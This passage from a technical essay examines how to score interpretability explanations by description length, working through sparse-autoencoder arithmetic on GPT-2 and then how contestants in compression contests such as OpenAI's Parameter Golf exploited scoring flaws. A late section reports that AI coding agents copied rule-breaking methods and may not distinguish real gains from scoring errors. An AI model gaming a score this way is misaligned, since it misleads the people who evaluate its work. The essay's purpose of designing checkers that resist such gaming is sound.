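Each feature value belongs to a single token, so more text does not justify storing it with more digits. Its precision must depend on how much error the checker tolerates. For normally distributed values with variance σ² and tolerated squared error δ, the standard formula gives ½ log2(σ²/δ) bits per value, or zero if σ² is smaller than δ. Halving the typical error adds one bit per value. The MNIST procedure also bases precision on the tolerated error, by rounding more coarsely until the error exceeds the tolerance,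 but it uses one step size for all features.

### Bits in the weights of a network

An explanation may also have to transmit a network's weights, and ½ log2 n bits per weight is often too much. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) replace this rule for neural networks. They prove, under technical conditions, that some two-part code exceeds the ideal length by only λ log2 n bits plus smaller terms. The learning coefficient λ measures how quickly the set of almost equally good weights shrinks as one demands a better fit. For an ordinary statistical model with d parameters, λ is d/2, which gives Rissanen's rule. If a network's output depends on two weights only through their product, and the product is not zero, the two together count as one parameter.

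Their code gives short codewords to networks that occupy a large volume of weight space, because such networks tolerate coarse rounding. They also show that the best grid spacing, measured by the difference in predictions, is of order 1/n. A finer grid separates networks that we cannot distinguish using the data.

Urdshals and colleagues experimented on Pythia, a family of open language models, using models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They measured how much they could compress the weights before the loss rose by a set amount, and compared this with estimates of λ. Models with larger estimates tended to be less compressible, and when the weights were compressed by rounding, the relationship was close to linear over much of training. However, nobody knows the true λ of a large language model, and the theorem only establishes that the code exists, so a checker cannot yet run its decoder.

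An ordinary lossless code needs fewer than the nominal 16 bits per weight. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) splits numbers in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, into their parts. The exponent has 8 bits but an entropy of only 2 to 3, because most weights are of similar size. The sign contributes about 1 bit and the remaining digits 6 to 7. The paper puts the total at 10 to 12 bits, although the parts add up to 9 to 11. If GPT-2 and the SAE's dictionary both take 11 bits per number instead of 16, sending GPT-2 with its input becomes shorter than sending the SAE's description at about 830,000 tokens, down from 1.2 million.

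When researchers round weights to a few bits, they also have to transmit the scale that turns the small whole numbers back into weights. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) adapted an 8-billion-weight safety classifier by training one additional number in each of its 32 layers. At 2 bits each, these numbers take 64 bits, but a separate 16-bit scale for every layer adds 512. Sharing one scale across all layers cuts the total from 576 to 80 bits. The original classifier adds no bits because it is part of the decoder.

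Lamb and colleagues use the description length to prove an upper limit on the classifier's error rate on new data, so they need a real prefix code. Their code also encodes the length of the file, which adds 11 bits to the 80. If the explainer picks one of K configurations after seeing the data, recording the choice takes another log2 K bits, rounded up. The shared scale gave the tightest limit in all 40 combinations of model, dataset and error measure. But as rounding gets coarser, the added error eventually outweighs the benefit of a shorter description. *Towards Provable and Scalable Training of Quantized Neural Networks with Ising Optimization* (2025) finds the same trade-off in a bound that counts B bits for each weight, and notes that this count can be too high because several bit strings may describe the same network.

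Some methods avoid choosing a precision by minimising a stand-in for the number of bits. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. The components are trained so that each input needs only a few of them and each consists of low-rank matrices. Rank is a reasonable stand-in, since a 768 × 768 matrix of rank one has 1,535 free numbers, while a general one has 589,824. The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks with a small error. Its objective can compare two decompositions of the same kind, but it does not give a description length that can be compared with that of an SAE or an English sentence.

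### A more complete count

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, bring most of these choices together in one score. They compare SAEs with block-sparse featurizers, in which b directions form a block that switches on or off as a whole. With G blocks, of which k are active, and a dataset of N tokens (patches of an image, in this case), the length per token is

L = log2 (number of ways to choose k of G blocks) + L(values) + L(residual) + L(dictionary)/N.

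The first term is the catalogue code. The value term uses the formula with σ² and δ, and the dictionary takes ½ log2 N bits per free parameter. Each name identifies a block of b directions, so larger blocks save bits on names. For example, with three directions per block, choosing 16 of 8,192 blocks takes 164 bits, while choosing the same 48 directions individually from 24,576 takes 497 bits.

Fel and colleagues trained 288 configurations on activations of DINOv3, a vision model, and calculated description lengths at four levels of tolerated error. They report that blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions. In the variant with the clearest result, the best blocks had two to four dimensions. In another, the best size was between one and three, where a block of size one is an ordinary SAE feature. They warn that description length changes little around the best size, and they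 regard only the direction of the effect as reliable.

The comparison is also less favourable to names than the formula suggests. The curves hold G and k fixed while b varies, so the names always take the same number of bits and any advantage must come from the smaller residual. Larger blocks also need a larger dictionary. With 8,192 three-dimensional blocks, the dictionary adds 187 bits per token over a million tokens, compared with 63 for single directions. Over 100 million tokens, the dictionary for the three-dimensional blocks adds only 2.5 bits per token.

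The choice of formula for the values also changes the score. In practice, Fel and colleagues replace the original formula with the smoother ½ log2(1 + σ²/δ). When a value's variance equals the tolerance, the original gives zero bits and the replacement gives half a bit. Both formulas estimate how many bits an ideal code would need for normally distributed values. They don't measure the size of an encoded file, so a checker has nothing to decode.

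## How should the errors of an explanation be counted?

The SAE's 1,405 bits per token reproduce GPT-2's activations only approximately, while the 5,376 bits for the raw activations cover every number to its last digit. Ayonrinde and colleagues themselves call the comparison "slightly unfair", because their SAE misses 7% of the variance. A checker can treat such errors in three ways:

- With a tolerance, any error below a set limit is free. In Ayonrinde and colleagues' score, the limit can apply either to the squared error of the activations or to the network's output loss.
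- With residual coding, the description also has to include the residual, so that the decoder recovers the target exactly.
- With output-loss pricing, the checker puts the reconstruction back into the network and charges for how much worse the network then predicts the next token.

For the same SAE, the charge can be nothing, almost 4,000 bits per token or a fraction of a bit.

### The length of a Gaussian residual

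To encode a residual, the sender rounds each of its numbers to a multiple of some step Δ. Let p be the probability density that the code assumes. If the step is small, the multiple nearest to r has a probability of about p(r) · Δ, so it takes −log2 p(r) − log2 Δ bits. For a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and variance σ²,

−log2 p(r) = ½ log2(2πσ²) + r² / (2σ² ln 2).

The average of r² is σ², so the average length is

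½ log2(2πeσ²) − log2 Δ = log2(σ/Δ) + 2.05 bits.

Halving the step adds one bit per number. An explanation that reduces the variance of a number from σ² to fσ² saves ½ log2(1/f) bits at any step that is small compared with the remaining error.

Exact recovery is one end of a general trade-off between length and error. Claude Shannon's rate-distortion function, which Mencattini and colleagues apply to SAEs, states the limit:

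R(D) = min I(X; X̂), over all reconstructions X̂ with average error at most D.

The mutual information I(X; X̂) is the average number of bits of information that the reconstruction contains about the target. A code with an average error of D needs at least R(D) bits per number, and codes for long blocks of numbers can come arbitrarily close to that minimum. For Gaussian numbers and squared error, R(D) is ½ log2(σ²/D), the formula given earlier for the precision of feature values.

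### From 3.8-fold compression to one percent

The next calculation is idealised and does not come from Ayonrinde and colleagues. It assumes that GPT-2's 768 activations are independent Gaussian variables with equal variance, that each takes 7 bits, and that the SAE leaves 7% of each activation's variance unexplained.

Without the SAE, each token takes 5,376 bits. Explaining 93% of the variance saves ½ log2(1/0.07), or about 1.92 bits per number, which is 1,473 bits per token, so the residual still takes about 3,903 bits. The SAE's message takes 1,404.6 bits before rounding, which would be a 3.8-fold compression if the residual were ignored. Including the residual brings the full description to about 5,307 bits per token, a saving of 69 bits, or about 1%.

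Allowing some error gives the same 69 bits if both sides may use the tolerance. By the rate-distortion formula, a code that uses no information about features can transmit the activations with a 7% error in 1,473 bits.

| Rule for errors | Without the SAE | With the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 7% error free for the SAE only | 5,376 | 1,405 |
| 7% error free for both | 1,473 | 1,405 |
| Exact recovery | 5,376 | 5,307 |

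The 1,473 bits are a theoretical limit. Rounding each number to a coarse grid and coding the results efficiently takes about 1,670 bits for the same error. The SAE uses about 16% fewer bits than this simpler method.

The smaller saving offsets the dictionary's 134.4 million bits only for texts of about 2 million tokens or more, instead of 34,000. From about 370,000 tokens, however, sending GPT-2's weights and the text already takes fewer bits than sending the raw activations. If recovery must be exact, the SAE is therefore never the shortest of the three descriptions.

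A saving of 1% can still be strong evidence of structure, because the bound on chance savings depends on the number of bits saved, not the percentage. Over 10 million tokens, 1% would be about 690 million bits, far more than it takes to encode the dictionary. But this would only be evidence against the hypothesis, which nobody believes, that activations are independent Gaussian numbers of equal variance.

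### When the assumptions fail

The saving is the difference between two large numbers, so a small change in either can change it a lot. The SAE has to explain about 92.1% of the variance to break even. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, the 2024 post in which Joseph Bloom released the SAE, reports 92.57% of the variance explained, 65.47 active features and a dictionary of 32 × 768 = 24,576 features. With these figures instead of the rounded ones, the saving drops from 69 bits to 27.

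By contrast, a better code for the message raises the saving to about 7%. It replaces the list of active features with a catalogue number, which removes 302 bits.

With 16-bit numbers throughout, the SAE's message grows to 1,990 bits but still shortens the residual by only 1,473 bits, so the full description is over 500 bits longer than the raw activations. The explainer can avoid this by keeping the feature values at 7 bits, because the residual corrects their rounding errors.

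The assumption of equal variance matters most. Suppose one of the 768 numbers holds 93% of the variance and the other 767 share the rest equally. An explanation that reproduces only the large number then explains 93% of the variance. If the small numbers take 7 bits each, the large one takes about 13.7, so this explanation saves at most 13.7 bits per token, rather than the 1,473 calculated under equal variance.

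Real networks come close to this. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied extremely large activation values that language models produce at a few positions. Because of these values, a single direction holds 96.85% of the variance at layer 6 of GPT-2. Their SAE explained 99.6% of the total variance but missed 14% of the variance outside that direction. For Qwen-2.5-7B, a larger language model, the SAE explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

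The idealised formula gives a saving of about 3,000 bits per token when applied to the total variance at layer 6 of GPT-2. When the dominant direction is treated separately, the formula gives 1,086 bits for the other 767 directions and only about ten more for the dominant one, because it is a single number. Delisle and Tan's SAE has 64 active features out of 3,072, so at 7 bits per value its message takes 1,189 bits with a list of names and 892 with a catalogue number. The total saving of about 1,096 bits lies between these two lengths, so whether this SAE saves anything depends on the code for the names.

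The variance outside the dominant direction is uneven too. In Delisle and Tan's measurements, 64 further directions hold about 46% of it. Using one Gaussian width for these 64 directions and another for the remaining 703 makes the code about 186 bits per token shorter than using a single width, without any features. The residual may be just as uneven, in which case its code would also get shorter. The equal-variance calculation can't show which code would shorten more.

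### Choosing the error model afterwards

An explainer who may choose the error model after seeing the residual gains another advantage. A Laplace distribution has more values near zero and more extreme values than a Gaussian with the same variance. If the residual follows a Laplace distribution, the matching code takes log2(σ/Δ) + 1.94 bits per number, which is 0.10 bits fewer than the Gaussian code. This saves 80 bits per token, more than the SAE's total saving of 69.

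Recording one choice between a Gaussian and a Laplace code for the entire file takes only a bit or two, and the shorter encoding of the residual is a real improvement. But the comparison is unfair if the raw activations have to keep the Gaussian code, since they may also fit a Laplace distribution better.

Choosing a code separately for every number is worse. If the explainer counts the shorter of the two codewords each time and doesn't record the choice, the lengths violate the Kraft inequality, because the corresponding probabilities add up to about 1.14. Correcting this adds 0.19 bits per number, or 146 bits per token.

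Some SAEs first divide each token's activations by their overall size, which also rescales the errors. If a token's activations are 16 times larger than usual, a fixed rounding step in rescaled units is 16 times coarser in the original units. This saves four bits for each of the token's 768 activations, or 3,072 bits in total, but the decoder recovers the activations less precisely.

Rescaling also changes the variance explained. Delisle and Tan examined SAEs that OpenAI had trained on normalised GPT-2 activations. The share of variance missed outside the dominant direction was 10.9 times the share missed overall in the original units, but only 1.03 times in the normalised units.

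### Errors measured at the output

A language model's loss is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is measured in nats, and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits. A rise of 0.1 nat therefore makes the text 0.14 bits per token longer when it is arithmetic-coded with the network's predictions. For the SAE in the example, Bloom's post reports that the loss rises from about 3.3 to 3.45 nats when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations. That rise of 0.15 nat is about 0.22 bits per token, whereas the residual takes 3,903 bits per token.

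The two amounts differ so much because they count the bits needed to encode different things. The residual has to restore 768 numbers to 7-bit precision, while the loss concerns a single token, which takes at most 15.6 bits even without any prediction. Many changes to the activations also barely affect the network's prediction of that token. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) formulates both as rate-distortion problems, where one limits damage to the network's task and the other limits squared error in the activations.

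A small number of bits can still mean considerable damage, since language models that differ several-fold in size can differ in loss by only a few tenths of a nat.

Adding the output loss to the length of the SAE's message does not work, because an empty message would always give the lowest total. GPT-2's own loss is 3.3 nats, or about 4.8 bits, per token. Someone who receives no message can give every token the same probability, which takes 15.6 bits, or 10.8 more. Naming a single active feature and its value takes 21.6 bits. Output loss can serve as a tolerance, or as a penalty on explanations that the explainer sends only once, such as a simplified version of the network. If a simplified network raises the loss by 0.22 bits per token, the penalty on a million tokens is 220,000 bits, which can sensibly be weighed against the bits saved in the weights.

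The loss also leaves out the network's predictions for tokens other than the correct one. Suppose that GPT-2 gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 and two others 0.4 and 0.1, and that the reconstruction swaps the last two probabilities. The loss on this token is unchanged, but the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages over all tokens according to the original network's probabilities, is 0.6 bits.

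Wes Gurnee preferred KL divergence for this reason in a 2024 post, *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*. A commenter replied that differences on other tokens may be noise that an explanation should ignore, but conceded that cases where the network is confidently wrong may be worth explaining.

### How much do the errors matter to the network?

Gurnee found that SAE errors in GPT-2's main activations changed its predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as random errors of the same size. This suggested that SAEs systematically leave out something the network uses. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, objected that real activations do not vary equally in all directions. They instead took error directions from the difference between two random vectors, drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Errors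 in these directions did roughly as much damage as SAE errors, though the comparison varied by layer. SAE errors therefore look less unusual, though they still change the network's predictions.

The residual also has structure. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that a linear function of the activations predicts about half of the error vector, though the share ranged from 15% to 72%. Larger SAEs mostly fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. Predictability alone does not rule out noise, because any noise the SAE drops is part of the activation and can be predictable from it. However, SAEs trained on the linearly predictable part of the error found more interpretable features than those trained on the rest, which suggests that the predictable part contains features the original SAE missed. Both parts raised the loss in proportion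 to their size.

The total variance that an explanation misses is a poor guide to the damage its errors cause. The table shows four of the models that Delisle and Tan tested, each with 64 active features per token.

| Model | Variance missed (%) | Variance missed outside the dominant direction (%) | Rise in loss (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 14.1 | 0.12 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.28 | 28.4 | 0.34 |
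| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.04 | 33.0 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.67 | 21.7 | 0.12 |

The SAE for Gemma misses 180 times as much variance as the one for Qwen but raises the loss less. Delisle and Tan then removed the dominant direction before training and sent it as one separate number. For Qwen, this reduced the error outside that direction by a third and the rise in loss by 44%. On tokens with very large activations, about 63 of the ordinary SAE's 64 active features had directions that overlapped with the dominant one.

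Results from two other papers also make squared error a weak basis for a tolerance, although each paper covers only a few models and tasks. *ReSAE* (2026) describes SAEs that explain less variance than ordinary ones but preserve the network's predictions better when they replace several layers at once. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares six SAEs at one place in a small Gemma model. Across three behaviours, the variance the SAEs missed had almost no correlation (between −0.11 and 0.03) with two measures of how badly the features' effects predicted behaviour in combination.

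### Noise or rare behaviour?

The case for a tolerance is that much of the residual may have no function. Lee and Heimersheim found that when they gradually enlarged an error in GPT-2's activations, the predictions at first hardly changed. A commenter on Gurnee's post argued that a network that stores many features in few dimensions may need to ignore small deviations, because the features would otherwise interfere with each other. In that case, the explainer must describe digits that the network ignores if exact recovery is required. In the GPT-2 example, the residual makes up almost three quarters of the full description.

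However, a small average error can hide a large error on rare inputs. In Mencattini and colleagues' toy model, when each feature represents one concept, leaving out a concept raises the error by exactly the probability that the concept occurs. In experiments on artificial data with 3,200 known features, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that one common type of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the features. The paper argues that training for reconstruction favours frequent features. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) finds that inputs unlike the training data often have larger reconstruction errors, so unusual cases are more likely to end up in the residual.

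An example shows how the three policies treat a rare feature. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 100,000, perhaps when a particular phrase triggers an unwanted behaviour, and accounts for 10% of the activation variance on that token. Leaving it out raises the average variance missed by 0.0001 percentage points. With a tolerance, even one fixed in advance, the explainer can usually leave the feature out without penalty.

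With residual coding and a Gaussian of fixed width, each omission of the feature adds about 790 bits. Adding the feature to the dictionary takes 5,376 bits, so including it shortens the total description after about seven occurrences, or 700,000 tokens. If errors are counted by output loss instead, and each omission makes the prediction 15.6 bits worse, it takes about 345 occurrences, or roughly 34 million tokens, to match the length of the dictionary entry alone. If the behaviour never occurs in the test text, leaving the feature out adds no bits under any of the three policies.

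## What happened when contestants competed on compression scores?

People who compete on compression scores look for bits that don't count under the rules. In 2001, Patrick Craig found some in the boundaries between files.

### Bits in file boundaries and file names

Mike Goldman offered $5,000 to anyone who paid a $100 entry fee and could compress a random file, which he would generate at whatever size they chose. Toohey (2025) recounts in *Coding challenge goes wrong* that Goldman agreed to accept several compressed files instead of one. A contestant named Craig asked for a file of 3,145,728 bytes, cut it into 219 pieces and left out one character at the cuts. His 156-byte decompressor joined the pieces and put the character back. The pieces took up 3,145,528 bytes, so with the decompressor the entry was 44 bytes smaller than the original file.

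These sizes imply that 200 characters were missing, although 219 pieces have 218 joins. The decompressor could put them back in the right places only because the file system stores the length of every file. Specifying 200 positions in a file of this size takes about 3,070 bits, or 384 bytes, which is more than the 200 bytes that Craig left out. *Compression of random binary data* (Jollans, 2017) quotes Steve D'Aprano, who made the same point that the files and the file-system information together are larger than the original.

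Goldman refused to pay because the data had only moved to another part of the file system. Craig replied that the challenge was about total file size and had nothing to do with compressing data. He eventually withdrew his claim, and Goldman kept the entry fee.

The Calgary Compression Challenge has a rule against this trick. Leonid Broukhis ran the contest from 1996 to 2016, and Mahoney continues it without prize money. Contestants compress a standard collection of 14 files totaling 3,141,622 bytes, and submit an archive that contains both the program and its data. If they submit more than one file, the score counts each file's size, the length of its name and another 4 bytes, which is enough to record any file length up to about 4 GB. Under this rule, Craig's 219 pieces would have added 876 bytes at 4 bytes per file and at least 219 for their names, making the entry over 1,000 bytes larger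 than the original.

Mahoney also wrote a joke compressor, BARF, that shows why the score has to count file names and the size of the program. BARF compresses each of the 14 Calgary files to one byte because those files are built into the program, which takes up about 1 MB. If it can't shorten some other file by ordinary means, it removes the first byte and records it in an ending added to the file's name, such as ".x1b". Repeating this shrinks any file to zero bytes but adds four characters to the name for each byte removed. Both tricks make the score worse under the Calgary rules.

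### Parameter Golf

OpenAI ran a much larger contest, Parameter Golf, from March 18 to April 30, 2026. Contestants had to train a small language model whose weights and training code together totalled at most 16 MB. Training could last at most ten minutes on eight H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre processor. Everyone used the same training and test text from FineWeb, a large collection of cleaned web pages.

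The score was the number of bits per byte of test text:

BPB = Σ −log2 p(t_k | t_1, …, t_(k−1)) / number of bytes,

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token t_k after seeing the tokens before it. Arithmetic coding with the same probabilities would produce a file of almost exactly this length. A model that considers all 256 possible bytes equally likely scores 8, and OpenAI's baseline model scored 1.2244. Dividing by bytes makes models with different vocabularies comparable, because the test text has the same number of bytes however a model cuts it into tokens.

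Contestants never had to produce a compressed file. A script added up the values of −log2 p, and nobody ran a decoder to recover the text.

For *Parameter Golf*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) collected all 2,037 pull requests, which are proposals to add code to the contest's public repository. The best score among the 61 entries on the verified leaderboard fell to 1.058 by the deadline, 13.6% below the baseline. A day later, OpenAI accepted a slightly better entry, which scored 1.0565 according to a participant's account, *Parameter Golf: Six Weeks to Build the Best LLM*.

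Some of the progress came from storing weights at 6 bits instead of 8, which freed about 4 MB that contestants used for a larger network. Entries with one bit per weight scored worse on average, although such averages also depend on what else the entries had in common.

Another improvement changed only how the model was evaluated. The baseline's evaluation cut the test text into blocks of 1,024 tokens and predicted each block separately, so the first tokens of a block had almost no context. Contestants instead moved a 1,024-token window forward 64 tokens at a time, which gave each scored token at least 960 tokens of context. This lowered the score by 0.032 and took 16 times as much computation.

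The best entries also kept training during scoring. They scored a piece of the test text, trained on it, and then scored the next piece. This is a prequential code, and it is legitimate because a decoder can also train on each piece after recovering it. Paudel and Sheshappanavar instead describe the method as adapting the model to the test text before scoring, which no decoder could copy because it would not have the text yet. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes an accepted entry that scored first and adapted only on text it had already scored.

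### Probabilities that add up to more than 1

Every so often, an entry appeared with a score below 1.0, far ahead of the rest, and others quickly built on it. The contest had started without a complete set of rules, and the participants settled on four conditions while it was running:

- The probability of a token may depend only on the tokens before it.
- The probabilities of all possible tokens must add up to exactly 1.
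- A model may train on a piece of the test text only after scoring it.
- A model may score each token only once.

One group of entries combined a neural network with PPM-D, a version of an older compression method called prediction by partial matching (PPM). PPM predicts the next byte by counting which bytes followed the same few bytes earlier in the text. It works well on repeated text, such as a long name that occurs many times in a novel. *Legality clarification*, a query in the contest's repository, found that these entries met three of the conditions but questioned whether their probabilities added up to 1.

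The network predicts tokens while PPM predicts bytes, so the entries had to convert token probabilities into byte probabilities. If the network gave an n-byte token probability p, they gave each of its bytes probability p^(1/n). Multiplying these byte probabilities gives p again, so the conversion doesn't change the network's own score.

A small invented vocabulary shows the mistake. Suppose the next token is "a" with probability 1/2, or "be" or "do" with probability 1/4 each. Under the conversion, "b" and "e" each get the square root of 1/4, which is 1/2, and so do "d" and "o". The next byte must be "a", "b" or "d", and each has a probability of 1/2, so the probabilities add up to 1.5 instead of 1.

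Suppose the combined predictor now includes a PPM predictor that has learned that "e" always follows "b" and "o" always follows "d". The combined predictor relies on PPM for the second byte, where PPM is certain, so that byte takes zero bits instead of one. The tokens "a", "be" and "do" then take one bit each. But only two one-bit strings exist, so no code can give all three tokens a one-bit codeword. The Kraft sum is also 1.5.

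A valid conversion gives "b" the combined probability of all tokens that begin with "b", which is 1/4. The "b" therefore takes two bits. The "e" after it takes none because no other token begins with "b", so PPM can't save any bits on it.

*PPM-D byte-level scoring is not a valid probability distribution*, by leon2k2k2k, a contestant who had submitted such an entry, reports a test of both conversions on one network. The network alone scored 1.083. Adding PPM-D appeared to improve the score by 0.051, to 1.032, under the invalid conversion, but a valid conversion gave 1.121, which is 0.038 worse than the network alone.

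A second predictor helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. The *Parameter Golf* retrospective explains that PPM-D added so little because it predicts well mainly where the text repeats itself, and the network usually predicts those places well too.

Two other corrections were larger. One entry claimed a score of 0.3922 using a table that counted which tokens had followed which contexts. The entry divided each count by the number of times the context had occurred. But the table was a hash table, in which unrelated items can share a slot, so the counts for all possible tokens could presumably add up to more than that number. *Rerun of #972 with actual full-vocab normalization* (AnirudhRahul, 2026) divided by the actual sum of the counts instead, and the score rose to 1.5134, worse than the network's score without the table.

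The other error was in the number of bytes. The contestant andrewbaggio1 reported that an entry with a score of 0.9485 scored 1.1289 when the bytes were counted correctly, so the original calculation had divided by about 19% too many bytes. The contest guide's answer to *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?* warns that such errors lead to disqualification and requires contestants to prove that their score is correct.

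| Error | Reported score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Counts divided by the wrong total | 0.3922 | 1.5134 |
| Too many bytes in the denominator | 0.9485 | 1.1289 |
| Invalid conversion for PPM-D | 1.032 | 1.121 |

Paudel and Sheshappanavar excluded 48 entries with scores below 0.9 from their analysis because they suspected that test data had leaked into training. That threshold removes a score of 0.3922 but keeps scores of 0.9485 and 1.032, so it can't separate valid entries from invalid ones.

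This casts doubt on one of their main conclusions. They found that competitive entries using one form of n-gram prediction (predicting from counts of short sequences, as PPM does) scored 0.080 better on average than other competitive entries, and concluded that the method had improved even strong entries. But contestants reported most of these scores themselves, and the best verified score improved by only about 0.007 during the last phase of the contest, when these methods became popular. Invalid probabilities could account for much of the 0.080 difference. The final best entry still used a simpler n-gram predictor, so the idea had some value.

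### Looking at the answer

That surviving predictor came from an entry with a different fault. The entry had three rules that used counts from recent text to raise the probability of likely next tokens. Two of them first checked whether the token the model was supposed to predict continued a word or started a new one. Contestants later removed these two rules and kept the third, which looks only at earlier tokens.

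Even a yes-or-no hint about the next token can lower the score substantially. If half of all tokens continue a word, knowing in advance which ones do provides one bit of information per token. With the larger vocabulary that most later entries used, a token covers about 3.7 bytes, so the hint could lower the score by up to 0.27 bits per byte. The actual entry gained less because its rules applied only when the counts gave a strong prediction.

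This fault also produces probabilities that add up to more than 1. Suppose the model rules out all new words whenever the right answer continues a word, and rules out all continuations whenever the right answer is a new word. If we compute the probability that each possible token would receive if it were the right answer, the continuations add up to 1 and the new words add up to another 1, for a total of 2.

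### Text without capitals

Another entry converted all text to lower case before splitting it into tokens. "The", "the" and "THE" then became the same token, which left more room in the vocabulary for other words. The text was also easier to predict without capitals. But lower-case text can't always be turned back into the original. For example, "polish" could refer to the language or to something for shoes. The entry compressed this simpler text but calculated its score by dividing by the number of bytes in the original. A ruling during the contest excluded the method.

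A later entry also stored words in lower case but added special tokens to mark capitals, so a decoder could restore the original text exactly. The tokens take few bits because capitals follow regular patterns, so the entry achieved much the same effect as the earlier method. Contestants used this method until the end of the contest. Paudel and Sheshappanavar count both methods as a single technique, so their estimate of its benefit mixes valid and invalid scores.

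### Test documents in the training data

On the last day of the contest, several entries beat the best valid score of 1.0576 by surprisingly large margins, the lowest reaching 1.043. The retrospective traces these scores to a script that many contestants had copied to prepare their data. The test text consisted of documents 0 to 49,999, but the script's default setting started the training data at document 10,000, so 40,000 of the 50,000 test documents were available for training.

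Most of the affected contestants had inherited the script without knowing about the error. One had found and fixed it eight days earlier, but it came back the same day. That contestant's own entry was the one that scored 1.043. After the disqualifications, the entry that scored 1.0576 was again the best, until the one that scored 1.0565 overtook it.

The leak lowered the score by only about 0.015, much less than the other faults had. Presumably, ten minutes of training left the models little time to memorise individual documents. So a leak can be hard to notice from the score alone, even when it affects most of the test documents.

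### What a decoder would have caught

If contestants had been required to produce a compressed file and a decoder, three of these faults would have come to light at once.

- **Probabilities above 1 in total:** Arithmetic coding assigns each possible next symbol its own part of an interval. Three symbols with a probability of 1/2 each don't fit, so their parts overlap and the decoder can't tell which symbol was meant. The encoder can shrink the parts until they fit, but in the example with "a", "b" and "d" this adds log2 1.5, or 0.58 bits, every time one of the three occurs.
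- **Looking at the answer:** The decoder has to know the probabilities before it can recover the next token, so it can't run a rule that needs to see that token first.
- **Missing capitals:** The decoder produces lower-case text, which doesn't match the target.

A decoder would also have exposed the wrong byte count, because the checker knows the size of the original file. Decoding the whole test text could take much longer than scoring it, since a decoder must recover each token before predicting the next, while a scoring script already has the text and can process many tokens at once. But decoding even a short stretch at the beginning would have revealed these faults. The compression challenge at Aveiro decoded every file, so no entry with any of these faults could have earned a valid score there.

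The leak is a different problem because the reported length is correct. A model that has trained on the test documents still gives valid probabilities, and a decoder that contains this model recovers every byte of the text. But the score no longer measures how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen. The bound on chance savings doesn't apply either, because the code's maker had access to the target before fixing the code. To find the leak, someone had to compare the training documents with the test documents.

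### Coding agents and invalid methods

According to OpenAI, the vast majority of contestants mentioned using AI coding agents. Agents made experiments easier to run and helped less experienced people take part. But when an entry that broke the rules got an unusually good score, other agents sometimes copied its method and developed it further.

At times, hundreds of entries arrived in a day, too many for OpenAI's staff to inspect by hand, so OpenAI built a triage bot using Codex, its coding agent, to look through new entries and flag some for human review. Participants also built their own tools to check whether an entry followed the rules. OpenAI reports that it judged and reproduced every entry on the leaderboard for records.

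Reproducing a score is a weaker check than decoding. If a scoring script adds up invalid probabilities, running it again gives the same invalid result. A reviewer has to find the error by reading the code, and can miss it. This matters for AI explainers, which could produce descriptions of a network in similar numbers. An agent that only tries to lower its score has no reason to prefer a gain from a better description to one from an error in the scoring script, and it may not be able to tell them apart.

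### Counting the model as well

Parameter Golf limited the size of the model and code but did not add that size to the score. The 16 MB limit is 128 million bits. If the test text is about 151 MB, counting the full 16 MB would add 0.85 bits per byte, almost as much as the best score.

| | Baseline | Final best entry |
|---|---|---|
| Score (bits per byte) | 1.224 | 1.057 |
| Compressed text (MB) | 23.1 | 19.9 |
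| Compressed text plus 16 MB (MB) | 39.1 | 35.9 |
| Score including the 16 MB (bits per byte) | 2.07 | 1.90 |

Counting the 16 MB in the score shrinks the improvement over the baseline from 13.7% to 8.1%. The order of the entries would hardly change if they all used the full 16 MB, but contestants would probably have built different models. Making the model 1 MB smaller would then have lowered the score by 0.053, about 50 times the final entry's lead over the previous best. One technique in the best entries added about 30 kB of corrections for rounding errors in the weights, so it would have been worth using only if it lowered the original score by more than 0.0016.

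Adding the size to the score also removes a reason to store test text in the model file, as it does in the Hutter Prize. At about 1.06 bits per byte, 1 MB can hold 7.6 MB of the test text in compressed form. Under a size limit alone, an entry with 1 MB to spare could store that text and lower its score by 0.053, unless a separate rule forbade it.

Even if the score had counted the size of the model, the entries that had trained on test documents would have kept their lead of 0.015. Their total would have been the length of a correct and slightly shorter description of the test text. The Hutter Prize accepts descriptions tuned to the target, but Parameter Golf was meant to measure prediction on new text, and counting the model's size doesn't correct for training on the test text.

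## How can a checker fix the code in advance, or charge for the choice of it?

If a checker publishes the complete code before any explainer sees the target, the bound on chance savings holds without any correction. This also avoids late disputes about which methods are valid. In Parameter Golf, by contrast, the rules were still being worked out as entries arrived.

### What a checker has to freeze

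To fix the code in advance, the checker must specify more than a type of model. If the checker announces only a Gaussian code for the residual, the width of the Gaussian could be written in the file with few digits or many, estimated by the decoder from the tokens it has already recovered, or set in advance in the rules. Each option gives a different length. Yang and colleagues explain that the Kraft inequality applies to a single probability distribution, not to a family of them. For the same reason, according to *Theory as data compression* (2026), a model defines no code until someone specifies how to use its distributions.

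The checker can settle all of these questions by publishing the decoder as a working program. The checker also has to publish the rounding step for the activations, the rule for errors, and the limits on time and memory. For a prequential code, the checker also has to publish how the data is divided into blocks, because this changes the code length.

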